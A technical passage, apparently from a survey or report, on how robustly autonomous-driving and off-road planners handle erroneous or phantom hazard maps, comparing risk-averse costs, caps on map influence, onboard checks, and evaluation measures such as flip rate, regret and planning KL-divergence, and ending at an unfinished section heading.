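Most defences against a bad map make the planner more cautious or reduce the map's influence. Caution helps when the map understates a hazard, but it usually makes phantom hazards more disruptive. Reducing the map's influence has the opposite effect. Only one of the tests below deliberately put phantom hazards into a learned driving planner's input. The other evidence comes from off-road robots, driving tests with undamaged maps, and arithmetic.

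### Costs that carry uncertainty

An ordinary cost map has one number per cell. A map can instead hold a range of possible costs for each cell, with a probability for each, and the planner can then use a cautious summary of them. One such summary is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation:

μ + κσ

A larger κ makes the planner more cautious. If the possible costs are normally distributed and κ is 1.645, the true cost exceeds the mean plus κ standard deviations only 5% of the time.

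Another summary is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst cases:

CVaR_α(C) = E[C | C ≥ v_α]

Here C is the uncertain cost and v_α is the level that C exceeds with probability α. With α = 0.2, CVaR is the average cost over the worst fifth of cases.

Suppose the marked pothole in the pothole scene has a 50% chance of existing. Its cost is 3 if it exists and 0 if it does not, so the mean and standard deviation of the cost are both 1.5.

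| Summary used | Pothole's cost | Total for staying in lane | Total for swerving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4 | stays |
| Mean + 1.645σ | 3.97 | 5.97 | 4 | swerves |
| Average of worst fifth | 3 | 5 | 4 | swerves |

The mean plus 1.645σ is higher than 3, the most the pothole can cost. CVaR can never exceed the worst possible cost.

With these numbers, both cautious summaries change the route for the worse, because swerving is worthwhile only if more than two thirds of such marks are real. A planner that uses the mean swerves only above that threshold, while one that uses either cautious summary swerves once the chance of a real pothole passes about 13%. At even odds, swerving has an expected regret of 1 and staying has 0.5. The extra regret is justified only if the worst outcome matters more than the average suggests.

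*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) includes a simulated pursuit task in which entering a danger zone earns 10 points nine times out of ten and loses 90 the other time. The average is zero, so a planner that uses averages has no reason to avoid the zone, but one that uses the worst tenth of cases does. On a task where the route to the goal passes close to danger, α, which sets how many of the worst cases CVaR counts, controls the trade-off between avoiding collisions and reaching the goal. The driving planner in *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) applies CVaR to how far the car falls short of a safe distance from other vehicles.

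Zuo, Prágr and colleagues (2026), in *ProTrav*, tested the mean plus κσ on a simulated wheeled robot near a cliff. The lidar data had gaps beyond the edge, and a map that filled them with the most likely height showed flat ground there. ProTrav instead generates many ground surfaces that fit the data. It calculates the slope, roughness and steps of each, converts them into costs, and takes the mean and standard deviation of the costs. If the surfaces drop away in different places, averaging them before calculating costs would produce a smooth surface that looks safer than most of them.

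| Cost used by the same planner | Success, easier route | Success, harder route |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the average surface | 20% | 0% |
| Average cost over many surfaces (κ = 0) | 80% | 0% |
| κ = 0.842 | 80% | 20% |
| κ = 1.645 | 90% | 90% |

Each figure comes from ten runs. On the easier route, most of the gain came from averaging the costs over many surfaces, and the uncertainty term added at most one success. On the harder route, the gain came from the uncertainty term, and without it the robot fell off the cliff in all ten runs. On mountain terrain, where the lidar data were dense, every version succeeded in every run and κ hardly affected how far the robot tilted.

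ProTrav's σ reflects only uncertainty about the height of the ground, which is what the map measures, so unknown grip does not increase it. In one trial with a real robot, the planner chose to drive up a mound of loose soil, and a supervisor stopped the robot because the soil offered little grip.

*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) tested CVaR on a full-size off-road vehicle on a snowy 1.4 km course. Its network predicts a distribution of costs for each cell, and the program becomes more cautious at high speed and less so when the vehicle makes little progress. At its most cautious, the program uses the average of the worst fifth of costs. The network also fills gaps in the map, which it learned to do from fuller maps that include later measurements.

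| Planner | Operator interventions | Of which for collisions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned cost, gaps left empty | 4 | 1 | 4.33 m/s |
| Learned cost, gaps filled | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| Learned cost, gaps filled, CVaR | 1 | 0 | 4.49 m/s |
| Hand-designed cost, gaps filled | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s |

The version with filled gaps needed two fewer interventions than the one with empty gaps, but it also used a larger network. CVaR removed one more intervention and slowed the vehicle by 6%. The hand-designed cost needed no more interventions than CVaR and was faster, but it had a collision. With counts this small, the ranking could easily change in another set of runs.

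The training data contained no traffic cones, and without CVaR the vehicle planned a path straight through a row of them. With CVaR, the cones' cost was high enough that it planned a path around them. This worked because the network's cost estimate for the cones was uncertain. If the estimate had been low with little uncertainty, the average of the worst fifth of the predicted costs would have been low too.

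Both systems calculate a cautious cost for each cell and add up the results. For a 40-point trajectory with a standard deviation of 0.05 per cell, κ = 1.645 adds 3.3 to the total. If the errors are independent, a cautious estimate for the whole trajectory would add only 0.5. Adding up cautious costs is therefore right only when the errors are perfectly correlated. Otherwise it penalises long stretches of slightly uncertain road too heavily.

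### Passing uncertainty on to the planner

A planner that takes the map as a network input can learn during training how much weight to give uncertain marks. Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues (2020) gave an early closed-loop demonstration in CARLA in *Driving Through Ghosts*. Their planner receives a grid of nearby objects, to which they added phantom objects that typically lasted two or three frames. Each object had a confidence value, generally lower for phantoms than for real ones. They trained one version on correct grids and another on grids with phantoms, in which an object's confidence set how strongly it appeared.

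| Planner | Phantoms present | Average speed | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on correct grids | no | 4.2 m/s | 0% |
| Trained on correct grids | yes | 3.2 m/s | 0% |
| Same, low-confidence objects removed | yes | 4.0 m/s | 5% |
| Trained with phantoms and confidence values | yes | 4.2 m/s | 5% |

The phantoms cut the first version's speed by about a quarter. Training with phantoms and confidence values restored it, but the test does not show which of the two helped. The 5% collision rate may mean that the planner also ignored some real objects, though Bühler and colleagues note that the collision figures have little statistical significance.

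The planner also kept its restored speed when the researchers shifted the confidence values away from those in training, whereas simply removing low-confidence objects gave 3.9 m/s under the same shift. But a falsified hazard report could have full confidence and stay on the map for days, so learning to ignore low-confidence objects that appear only briefly would not help a planner ignore it.

*SUPER-AD* (Ryu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses an uncertain map to rank trajectories. Its network uses camera images to predict a logit for each type of ground in each cell, along with a standard deviation. The program draws many random logits from these distributions, converts them to probabilities and averages them to get the probability that the cell is drivable. In a simplified case with two types of ground, a logit of 4.6 gives a probability of 99%, but a standard deviation of 4 lowers it to about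 85%.

The cell's safety score is then

S = p(1 − H) + 0.5H

where H measures doubt, from 0 when p is 0 or 1 to 1 when p is a half. In the example, the extra uncertainty lowers S from 0.95 to 0.64. Unlike μ + κσ, this formula moves doubtful hazards towards the middle as well as doubtful road, so it can also soften a phantom. But the program discards any trajectory that crosses a cell classed as non-drivable, so a confident phantom still eliminates a good trajectory.

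A trajectory's map score is the value of S in its worst cell. Because S always rises with p, the formula for S cannot change how the map alone ranks trajectories. It can only change how much the map counts relative to the planner's own preferences, much as changing λ does.

On difficult NAVSIM scenes, the planner scored 59.7 without the map, 66.6 with a map that left out uncertainty and 69.2 with one that included it. Adding a training term for lane-keeping raised the score to 69.7, so the map accounted for most of the gain. With the lane-keeping term in place, including uncertainty lowered the score for progress from 84.8 to 83.3, so the extra caution slowed the planner somewhat. Attaching uncertainty to predicted road lines instead of a grid gave 59.0, no better than having no map. Ryu and colleagues did not add errors to any of these maps.

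An uncertainty estimate helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that errors are about as large and as frequent as the map predicts. If the planner uses the cautious cost μ + κσ with κ = 1.645, an error of 0.2 in σ changes the cost by 0.33, as much as an error of 0.33 in the mean would. Suppose a pothole mark has a mean cost of 1.5. If the map gives σ as 0.2, the cautious cost is 1.83 and the car stays in its lane. If the map gives σ as 0.4, the cost is 2.16 and the car swerves, because the planner cannot distinguish a larger σ from a worse pothole.

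Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, gave a planner wrong uncertainty estimates and tested it in nuPlan, in closed loop with reactive traffic. Their hand-written planner keeps the car out of the area where another vehicle may be, and enlarges that area when the forecast is less certain. The forecasts came from one of two learned models, HAICU or Trajectron++, and the researchers multiplied the predicted variance by a factor before passing it to the planner. A factor of 5 makes that area about 2.2 times as wide.

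| Variance multiplied by | HAICU | Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 1/3 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Overstated uncertainty lowered the overall score with both models. Reducing HAICU's variance seemed to help slightly, which suggests its forecasts were too cautious, but the gain is within the margin of error. With the smaller variance, the car also made more progress and had a shorter time to collision. Trajectron++'s overall score fell fairly steadily. Shah and colleagues describe its response as erratic, which is true of its progress and time to collision. The forecasts were of vehicles, so the test is only indirect evidence about hazard maps.

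The main comparison in the same paper is weaker evidence for passing uncertainty on. HAICU can use the probability that an object is, say, a car or a pedestrian, and Trajectron++ cannot. With eight-second forecasts, HAICU scored 0.79 and Trajectron++ 0.55. But nuPlan does not supply these class probabilities, so HAICU scored higher without them. It may have learned better forecasts by training with them on other data. Shah and colleagues also call HAICU's forecasts better calibrated. The forecasts gave higher probability to what actually happened, but on nuPlan a direct measure of calibration error was no better than for Trajectron++. At eight seconds the error was 0.13 for both, and at three seconds it was 0.19 for HAICU and 0.17 for Trajectron++.

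### Limits on the map's influence

An engineer can also limit what any map can make the car do, without estimating the map's uncertainty. The simplest way is to cap the cost. Suppose a map marks a hazard with a total cost of 20 across the lane, and the planner can avoid it in three ways. Compared with driving straight on, the imitation prior adds a penalty of 2 for moving over within the lane, 6 for crossing the centre line and 15 for driving onto the verge. Parked cars or the hazard's width may rule out the options with lower penalties. At λ = 1, the planner will accept a detour only if its penalty is below the capped cost.

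| Cap on the hazard's total cost | Moves over within lane | Crosses centre line | Drives onto verge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | yes | yes | yes |
| 10 | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | no | no |
| 1 | no | no | no |

Each "yes" is an unnecessary manoeuvre if the hazard is a phantom, and each "no" means that the car drives into a real hazard when no easier detour is available. A cap of 4 stops a phantom from sending the car into oncoming traffic, but also keeps it from crossing an empty lane to avoid a real obstruction. The numbers are invented, but the trade-off does not depend on them, because the planner receives the same map whether or not the hazard is real.

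Capping each cell limits cost less than capping the total. With a cap of 1 per cell, a closure 20 metres long that covers 18 trajectory points can still add 18 to the trajectory's cost. A cap also erases differences between hazards above it, so a planner that has to cross one of two hazards may not distinguish a deep pothole from a wall. If the planner steers by the slope of the map, a capped area is flat and doesn't push the trajectory in any direction.

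An alternative is to limit how far the plan may depart from the imitation prior q. The planner finds the lowest −log q of any trajectory, discards trajectories that exceed it by more than a fixed amount B, and applies the map to the rest. Capping map costs gives a similar guarantee indirectly. If the costs are never negative and a trajectory's total map cost cannot exceed K, the chosen trajectory's −log q is at most λK above the lowest. Unlike a cap, a limit on departure leaves the map costs unchanged, so a wall can still have a higher cost than a pothole.

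This limit prevents only unusual trajectories, so a phantom can still cause an ordinary-looking lane change. It also depends on the prior recognising dangerous trajectories, which it failed to do on the unfamiliar CARLA roads described earlier. If an unusual trajectory is the only way to avoid a real obstruction, the limit blocks it unless the program can override the limit in an emergency.

An engineer can account for stale maps by lowering λ as the map ages. If half of all potholes are repaired within 30 days, halving the cost of a 30-day-old pothole mark lowers it from 3 to 1.5, and the car stays in its lane. A more serious hazard with a cost of 20 would still count as 10. These reduced values are the expected costs if the engineer knows how quickly such hazards disappear.

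The program should discount hazards by age, at a separate rate for each kind of hazard. If it halved the weight of the whole map every 30 days, a permanent utility pole with a cost of 20 would count as only about 0.3 after six months.

A moving hazard's position usually becomes less certain as the observation ages, so the program should widen the hazard's mark on the map instead of weakening it. A cyclist who may brake or accelerate at 2 m/s² could be 25 cm from the forecast position after half a second and 4 metres from it after two seconds. The wider mark is more likely to cover the cyclist, but it also blocks more road.

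When a planner takes the map as a network input, the nearest equivalent to lowering λ is to train it with parts of the map missing or out of place. *NavMapFusion* and Shon and colleagues did this with map-building models.

### Onboard checks and fallbacks

A car can check the map against what its sensors detect instead of trusting the map less everywhere. Look names two existing systems, SafetyNet and InterFuser, that use handwritten rules to check or constrain a learned planner's output. UniAD moves its planned points away from areas where it predicts other objects will be. But a check that uses the same faulty map as the planner can miss the planner's mistake.

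A sensor check should remove a mark from the map only if the sensors have a clear view of the spot and can reliably detect that kind of hazard. The second condition matters in cases like the June 2026 recall, where Waymo's software failed to recognise some construction zones. A correct roadworks map would not have helped there if the check could delete any closure the software failed to recognise.

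The check also has to finish in time. When Bühler and colleagues limited their planner's view around the car, it completed 97.5% of runs with an 18-metre view but only 57.5% with a 12-metre view. The car averaged about 4 m/s in these tests. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a faster car needs a much longer view.

A bend can block such a view. If a slip road has a radius of 50 metres and a wall 3 metres inside the car's path, the view ahead along the curve is about 35 metres. With half a second of delay and comfortable braking at 3 m/s², the car can stop within that distance only from 47 km/h or less. From 60 km/h it needs 55 metres. Hard braking would reduce this to 28 metres on a dry road, but only to 43 on a wet road that allows 4 m/s². A map that marks a closure beyond the bend can therefore be useful before the sensors can confirm it, because the car can slow down before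 the bend and check the closure when it comes into view.

Deep water is harder to check, because cameras and lidar can detect its surface but not measure its depth. In the flood incident that NHTSA's filing describes, slowing down was not enough, because the car still drove into the water. According to TTNews (2026), Waymo then limited access to faster roads where flash floods might occur, which kept cars away from water whose depth they could not measure.

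For many other hazards, slowing down is a good response to doubt. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) builds this response into the planner's cost. The map marks places where something may be hidden from view, and the cost of each trajectory point is the risk there multiplied by the square of the car's speed. Halving the speed cuts that cost to a quarter, so the planner can respond to a doubtful mark by slowing down without leaving its lane.

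Driving 50 metres at 7.5 m/s instead of 15 because of a phantom hazard adds 3.3 seconds. If the hazard is real, the lower speed cuts the car's comfortable stopping distance from 37.5 metres to 9. Low speed is also why the off-road robot described earlier could stop for an unmapped sand heap.

On a motorway, however, an unexpectedly slow car endangers the traffic behind it, and a stopped one is worse. Stopping can also leave a car on a level crossing or in rising water. If a planner stops for every unconfirmed mark, a single false mark across the road blocks a lane, and on a shared map it would stop every car that uses the map.

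Even stopping for a real hazard can cause trouble. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several Waymo cars could not get through flooded San Francisco streets during a storm in November 2026 and caused traffic jams. Waymo temporarily suspended service in the city.

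## How to measure sensitivity to map quality

No published study appears to have degraded a learned driving planner's map by increasing amounts and reported which trajectories the planner then chose. The closest experiments degraded the map of a planner that does not drive a car, degraded a different input to a driving planner, or altered the map used by a model that predicts other vehicles' movements.

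*NavOne* (2026) describes a learned planner that follows written directions across a map seen from above. In one test, the researchers gave random labels to some parts of the map, switched some cells between free and occupied, and added noise to the colours. At the 30% damage level, the success rate fell from 47.1% to 29.7%. Training with 10% damage raised the success rate at every damage level without lowering it on clean maps. But the researchers applied all three kinds of damage at once, so the results do not show which kind lowered the success rate most.

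*PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) gives driving planners stored street-level photographs of the route ahead. A learned gate controls how much the photographs affect the plan, and a fixed set of learned values serves as a fallback. Yeon and colleagues report that this fallback works safely when the photographs become unreliable. A photograph does not assign costs to places on the road, so this is weak evidence about how planners respond to a misplaced pothole mark.

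Changing the map had a much larger effect in a forecasting test. *Stay on Track* (2023) reports that when researchers bent the mapped road into a double turn, the share of off-road forecasts from the program LaneGCN rose from 0.7% to 63.9%. The share rose by only 2.5 percentage points for a version that forecasts positions relative to the lane. The altered scenes were also harder because none had a straight road, but this cannot explain why one version failed so much more often than the other.

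### Changing one input at a time

In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) changed one input of a released driving model at a time and kept everything else fixed. The same method would work for maps.

Zhu and colleagues kept the camera images fixed and changed only the car's measured acceleration. A planner fine-tuned on human driving slowed down in response to the acceleration value rather than the scene, much as Löwens and colleagues' planners could do without cameras on NAVSIM. Zhu and colleagues corrected this by setting the acceleration to zero in half of the training samples and adding noise to the rest.

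In another probe, they varied only the speed input and measured how much faster the start of the planned trajectory was than that speed.

| Planner | Excess speed at the start of the plan | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.18 m/s | 0.698 | 82.2% |
| Fine-tuned on human driving | 0.64 m/s | 0.784 | 84.4% |
| Fine-tuned, then trained to raise the open-loop score | 0.70 m/s | 0.809 | 78.1% |
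| Fine-tuned, then trained on the results of repeated replanning | −0.07 m/s | 0.785 | 95.2% |

The planner with the best open-loop score had the worst closed-loop success rate. The closed-loop test had 90 events, so one percentage point is about one event. The first three success rates are fairly close, but the gain to 95.2% is much larger.

The excess speed barely affects the open-loop score. When Zhu and colleagues made the first part of the human trajectory 1 m/s faster in 300 training frames, the score changed by less than 0.001 on average. In closed loop, the planner replans every 0.53 seconds and the car drives only the start of each plan, so the excess repeats. If it added up in full, 0.70 m/s per plan would make the car about 5 m/s faster after four seconds. If a map error moved each plan slightly to the left, those shifts could add up in the same way.

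Open-loop scores did not predict closed-loop results. In events where two versions of the planner had different closed-loop outcomes, the more successful version had the better open-loop score only 43% of the time in one comparison and 49% in another, no better than guessing. An approximation of closed-loop driving that takes less computation, because it updates the car's own state but keeps the recorded images, gave the more successful version the better score 73% and 69% of the time.

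None of these probes changed a hazard map. But Zhu and colleagues also varied the quality of the object detections they gave to two planners, in closed-loop runs of 16 seconds. The table shows results for two of the three detectors, before and after the researchers adapted each one to the car's cameras.

| Objects supplied | Detection accuracy | Success, hand-written planner (PDM-Closed) | Success, learned planner (Diffusion Planner) |
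|---|---|---|---|
| Correct objects | – | 89.7% | 56.8% |
| First detector, original | 0.029 | 71.4% | 48.0% |
| First detector, adapted | 0.450 | 79.9% | 60.7% |
| Second detector, original | 0.204 | 76.3% | 59.4% |
| Second detector, adapted | 0.405 | 82.4% | 58.9% |

The hand-written planner did best with the correct objects and improved with each adapted detector. The learned planner had a slightly higher success rate with three of the imperfect object sets than with the correct objects. These differences of a few points may be chance, but they are a reason why a test should not assume that a learned planner drives best with the correct map.

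### A test for map errors

A similar test for hazard maps could have six steps.

1. Choose the scenes and make a correct map for each. Include hazards that only the map shows, hazards that the sensors can also detect, and roads with no hazards.
2. Freeze the planner's weights and random numbers, along with its candidate trajectories if it uses a fixed list.
3. Run every scene with the correct map, then run it again with different random numbers.
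4. Run every scene with no map, then with the map of another scene.
5. Damage the correct map with one kind of error at a time, at five or six levels of severity, and run every scene at each level.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 in closed loop.

Scenes with roadworks are now easier to obtain. *Dash2Sim* (2026) turns dashcam videos of work zones into scenes for nuPlan's closed-loop simulator. It recovers the positions of objects such as cones and arrow boards, and takes the lanes from OpenStreetMap. An experimenter could make a correct cost map by including the recovered cones and a stale one by leaving them out.

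Freezing the planner's weights separates the effect of the map from the effect of training. *MP3* gave its planner the true road map instead of the predicted one, and the car always followed its route. But *MP3* retrained the planner for this test, so the result reflects both the better map and the weights adapted to it.

Fixing the random numbers matters most for diffusion planners, because they can produce different trajectories from the same map. If new random numbers alone change the planner's choice in 8% of scenes, a change in 10% of scenes with a damaged map is barely above that rate. A simulator can add its own variation. When Zhu and colleagues replaced real images with simulated ones of the same moments, the planner's decision to go or stop changed in 1% of frames.

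Every planner in a comparison also needs to receive the same errors. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes position errors that depend only on the scene and a seed number, so both versions of a planner received the same errors. For a map, the experimenter can pick one direction of displacement at random for each scene and use it at every severity. Any difference in a planner's results between half a metre and one metre then comes from the distance alone.

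Running the planner without a map shows how well it drives using only its other inputs. For a planner that adds map costs to its own scores, this means setting their weight λ to zero. For a network that takes the map as an input, an empty grid may be unlike anything in training, so a second planner trained without a map is a fairer comparison.

Replacing the correct map with one from another scene tests whether the planner uses the positions of hazards. A planner might slow down whenever its map contains high values, wherever they are. It would then drive differently with the correct map than with no map, which could wrongly suggest that it uses the positions. If it drives the same way with the correct map and the replacement, it is not using them. The replacement must show hazards within the car's reach, because hazards only on distant side streets would not change a good planner's route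 or speed either.

An experimenter can also shuffle the marks within one map, which keeps the total amount of hazard but removes the layout. Zhu and colleagues applied the same idea to camera images, scrambling each one so that it kept its overall mix of fine and coarse detail but showed no recognisable scene. They used the scrambled images to find which parts of a detector's output did not depend on the scene.

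The severity levels should be close together, because a planner's response can change suddenly. In one scene in *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a planner scored 94.4 with clear camera images and 86.4 with a blur radius of 5, then drove off the permitted road area at a radius of 6. *GWMDriveVLA* selected the scene with a rule that required this failure, so the scene is not typical, but testing only radii of 0 and 5 would have missed the failure.

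One severity level is also not enough to rank planners. *Multi-Sample Long Range Path Planning under Sensing Uncertainty for Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2024) compares path planners at three levels of sensing noise. Its proposed planner matched or outperformed the others at medium noise and was clearly the best at high noise. Considering more candidate paths made a simpler planner worse at high noise, as the optimiser's curse would predict. Testing each kind of error separately also helps. *Online Navigation Refinement* (2025) evaluates a program that matches a navigation map to the lanes a car detects. It reports separate tests for a shifted map, distorted lines and missing lines, each at three levels.

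In closed loop, a phantom hazard has to stay in the same place on the road as the car approaches. If the program draws new errors each time the planner replans, they partly cancel, and the test measures the effect of errors that keep changing instead of one that persists. Closed-loop runs also diverge after the first different choice, so comparing them moment by moment soon stops making sense. To count changed choices fairly, the experimenter can follow the run with the correct map, pause it at regular intervals, and record what the planner chooses from that point when given each damaged map.

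A planner's observations can differ between open-loop and closed-loop runs of the same scene, as *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) warns in its comparison of 286 matched scenes. In one scene, a planner trained to raise its open-loop score sped up from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s over eight updates and left the road after four seconds. The version without this training stayed on the road but had a lower open-loop score for the scene.

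### Comparing the measures

Suppose the planner chooses trajectory sᵢ in scene i with the correct map and sᵢ′ with the damaged one. With N scenes, the simplest measures are

flip rate = (number of scenes where sᵢ′ ≠ sᵢ) / N

mean distance between plans = (1/N) Σ d(sᵢ, sᵢ′)

mean regret = (1/N) Σ [Jᵢ(sᵢ′) − Jᵢ(sᵢ)]

where d is the average distance between the two trajectories at the same moments, and Jᵢ is the total cost of a trajectory on the correct map, including the imitation prior.

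If a planner can adjust its trajectory continuously, the trajectory will change slightly in almost every scene, and counting every change would put the flip rate close to 100%. The experimenter therefore has to count only changes of manoeuvre, or changes beyond a set distance. Categories that are too coarse, however, can hide a response. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) changed the predicted motion of nearby vehicles inside a driving model. In some cases the car's planned position stayed in the same grid cell, so any smaller change was invisible. In others, correcting a wrong prediction made the plan turn the wrong way, and a flip rate would not distinguish this from an improvement.

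The three planners in the next table are invented. Each drives 100 scenes with a damaged map, 50 of which contain a real pothole.

| Invented planner | Flip rate | Mean distance between plans | Mean regret | Potholes hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 40 changes of 10 cm, each with a regret of 0.02 | 40% | 4 cm | 0.008 | 2 of 50 |
| B: 2 changes of 2 m, each with a regret of 5 | 2% | 4 cm | 0.10 | 4 of 50 |
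| C: ignores the map | 0% | 0 cm | 0 | 40 of 50 |

Planner A has a high flip rate because it keeps switching between nearly identical trajectories. Planner B changes its choice in only two scenes, but its mean regret is more than twelve times Planner A's. The mean distance is the same for both, so it does not distinguish them.

Planner C makes the same choice whatever the map contains, so it has perfect scores for flip rate, distance and regret, but it hits most of the potholes. Regret measured against the planner's own choice with the correct map shows only the harm that map errors cause. To detect a planner that never used the map, the experimenter also has to count hazards hit or compare each choice with the best available trajectory.

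Regret also depends on the cost formula, so the regrets of two planners with different cost weights are comparable only if the experimenter scores both with the same formula. If that formula differs from the planner's own, regret can be negative, because a damaged map may by chance produce a trajectory that scores better. Such cases should stay in the average, since removing them would exaggerate the harm.

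Counts of hazards hit and collisions do not depend on a cost formula, but measuring them requires closed-loop runs and usually many more scenes. A test should report hazards hit, collisions and time in the wrong lane separately. Otherwise, a map that prevents ten jolts but causes one head-on collision could look like an improvement.

### Finding the break-even error

To find the break-even error, the experimenter compares the planner's results with damaged maps to its results with no map. In this invented example, the error is a sideways shift of every mark on the map, and lower totals are better.

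| Map supplied | Mean total cost on the correct map |
|---|---|
| Correct | 4.0 |
| Displaced by 0.25 m | 4.1 |
| Displaced by 0.5 m | 4.4 |
| Displaced by 1 m | 5.3 |
| None | 5.0 |

The total crosses 5.0 between displacements of 0.5 and 1 metre. Linear interpolation between those points gives a break-even error of about 0.83 metres.

The break-even error depends on the measure and the scenes. If phantom potholes only add swerves, they never make a car hit more real ones, so a count of potholes hit might show no break-even error for phantoms, while time in the wrong lane would show one at a small error. A map helps more on roads with many hidden hazards, so a planner there can tolerate a larger error before the map stops being useful.

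The break-even error is hard to find if the correct map improves driving only slightly. In a difficult NAVSIM test, Yeon and colleagues' photographs raised the LTF planner's score from 24.7 to 32.4, but DrivoR's only from 48.9 to 49.6. A one-point uncertainty in DrivoR's scores would be larger than its entire 0.7-point gain, so almost any map error could be the break-even one.

### Planning KL-divergence

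Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed one of the first measures of how perception errors affect a plan. They trained a neural planner that divides the ground around the car into 30 cm cells and predicts the probability that the car will be in each one, at 16 moments over the next four seconds. They ran it once with the correct objects and once with the objects from a detector. For each moment, they compared the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

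D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)]

where P uses the correct objects and Q the detected ones. Planning KL-divergence is the sum of these values over all the moments. It is zero if the detector is perfect and grows as the two predictions move apart.

The same formula could compare a planner's preferences under a correct and a damaged hazard map. Suppose the planner can only stay in its lane or swerve, and under the correct map it stays with 80% probability and swerves with 20%. If a damaged map changes these to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.09, although the preferred manoeuvre is the same. If the probabilities change from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the preferred manoeuvre changes but the divergence is only 0.0008. The divergence is a useful addition to the flip rate because it can detect a weakening preference before the choice changes and gives little weight to changes between nearly tied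 manoeuvres.

Philion and colleagues tested the divergence by displacing, rotating or removing correct objects, or adding false ones, in increasing amounts. The divergence rose with each kind of error. It was higher when the missing vehicles were close or fast, while a standard detection score stayed about the same whichever objects were missing. When they placed a false object at each point of a grid in turn, the most harmful positions were mostly on the car's likely path. An experimenter could find the positions where a planner is most sensitive in the same way, by moving one false pothole around the hazard map.

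Philion and colleagues also asked people which of two sets of errors was more dangerous in each of 75 scenes where the two measures disagreed. People agreed with planning KL-divergence in 79% of 730 responses. They note that some participants may have misunderstood the task, because their comments described collisions that the pictures did not show.

Planning KL-divergence can change greatly when detection accuracy barely does. In a later analysis, *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020), one detector's accuracy was 0.49 when the car was stationary and 0.51 when it was moving very slowly, but planning KL-divergence was 0.13 for the stationary car and 1.35 for the moving one. This makes sense, since a stationary car's plan often stays the same whatever is around it. The paper also points out that the planner does not receive the car's route, so at a junction it may lack the information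 to determine which way the car should turn.

Other limits matter more for hazard maps. The divergence measures how much the plan changes, not how much worse it gets, so a needless swerve onto an empty verge can have the same value as one into oncoming traffic. Philion and colleagues' planner is also a stand-in for the planner in the car, which may respond differently to the same error.

The formula also needs probabilities, but many planners output only one trajectory. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) avoids KL measures for this reason. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) replaces the single trajectory with a narrow bell curve around it. The divergence is then at most a constant times the average squared distance between plans, plus another constant. For such a planner, reporting the distance is simpler.

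An error can also bring the planner close to a bad choice without changing the plan much. In one scene in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, false objects near the car greatly changed the planning costs but hardly affected the plan. A test of a planner with explicit scores should record the margin in every scene, because a slightly larger error might have changed the choice.

### The regret metric

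Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, used regret to find the forecasting errors that harm a robot's decisions. After a drive, their program rescores every candidate trajectory using the other road users' actual movements instead of the forecast. Ordinary regret is the best candidate's reward minus the reward of the trajectory the car drove.

This can give misleading comparisons between scenes. In one of their examples, a car wrongly expected a stopped truck to move and hit it. In another, a car swerved sharply to avoid traffic. The regrets were 11.4 and 11.7, which made the swerve look slightly worse. Nakamura and colleagues therefore convert the rewards to probabilities, with each trajectory's probability proportional to exp(reward), and define

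generalised regret = P(best trajectory) − P(chosen trajectory)

The collision then scored 0.56 and the swerve 0.34.

In the pothole scene, if reward is minus the total cost, driving into the real pothole has a generalised regret of 0.46 and swerving round a phantom one has 0.76. Their ordinary regrets, 1 and 2, are in the same order. But generalised regret cannot exceed 1, so it hardly distinguishes an extra cost of 10 from one of 1,000. It also depends on the number of candidates. If the list contains five equally good swerves instead of one, they share the probability, and the generalised regret of driving into the pothole falls from 0.46 to 0.12. Comparisons between maps should therefore use the same candidates.

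The measure also works for planners without explicit rewards. For a small robot with such a planner, Nakamura and colleagues estimated how likely each action was from 250 sampled plans. Generalised regret was 0.31 for a wrong forecast that led to a near-collision with a pedestrian and 0.05 for one that did no harm. The same approach could measure how a damaged map affects a planner that takes the map as a network input.

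They also ranked 96 simulated driving scenes, once by forecasting error and once by regret. The 20 worst scenes by each measure overlapped by only 35%. A large error about a distant vehicle can leave the plan unchanged, and map accuracy is a poor predictor of harm for the same reason.

Nakamura and colleagues then retrained the forecaster on the 20 scenes with the highest regret. This reduced the collision cost in new high-regret scenes from 10.8 to 3.8, while retraining on 20 random scenes reduced it to 7.2. But average regret fell to 0.016 with either set, and the test included only three high-regret scenes. There is therefore better evidence that regret can identify harmful errors than that it chooses the best training data.

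Pei and colleagues later used regret to compare the trajectory their planner chose with the best one on its list, as described earlier. This includes mistakes that the planner would make even with perfect information. For a map test, it helps to split the total into two parts:

J(chosen with damaged map) − J(best available) = [J(chosen with damaged map) − J(chosen with correct map)] + [J(chosen with correct map) − J(best available)]

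The first bracket is the regret caused by the map error. The second is what the planner loses even with a correct map, and it would show that the hypothetical planner C ignores the map.

### How many scenes a test needs

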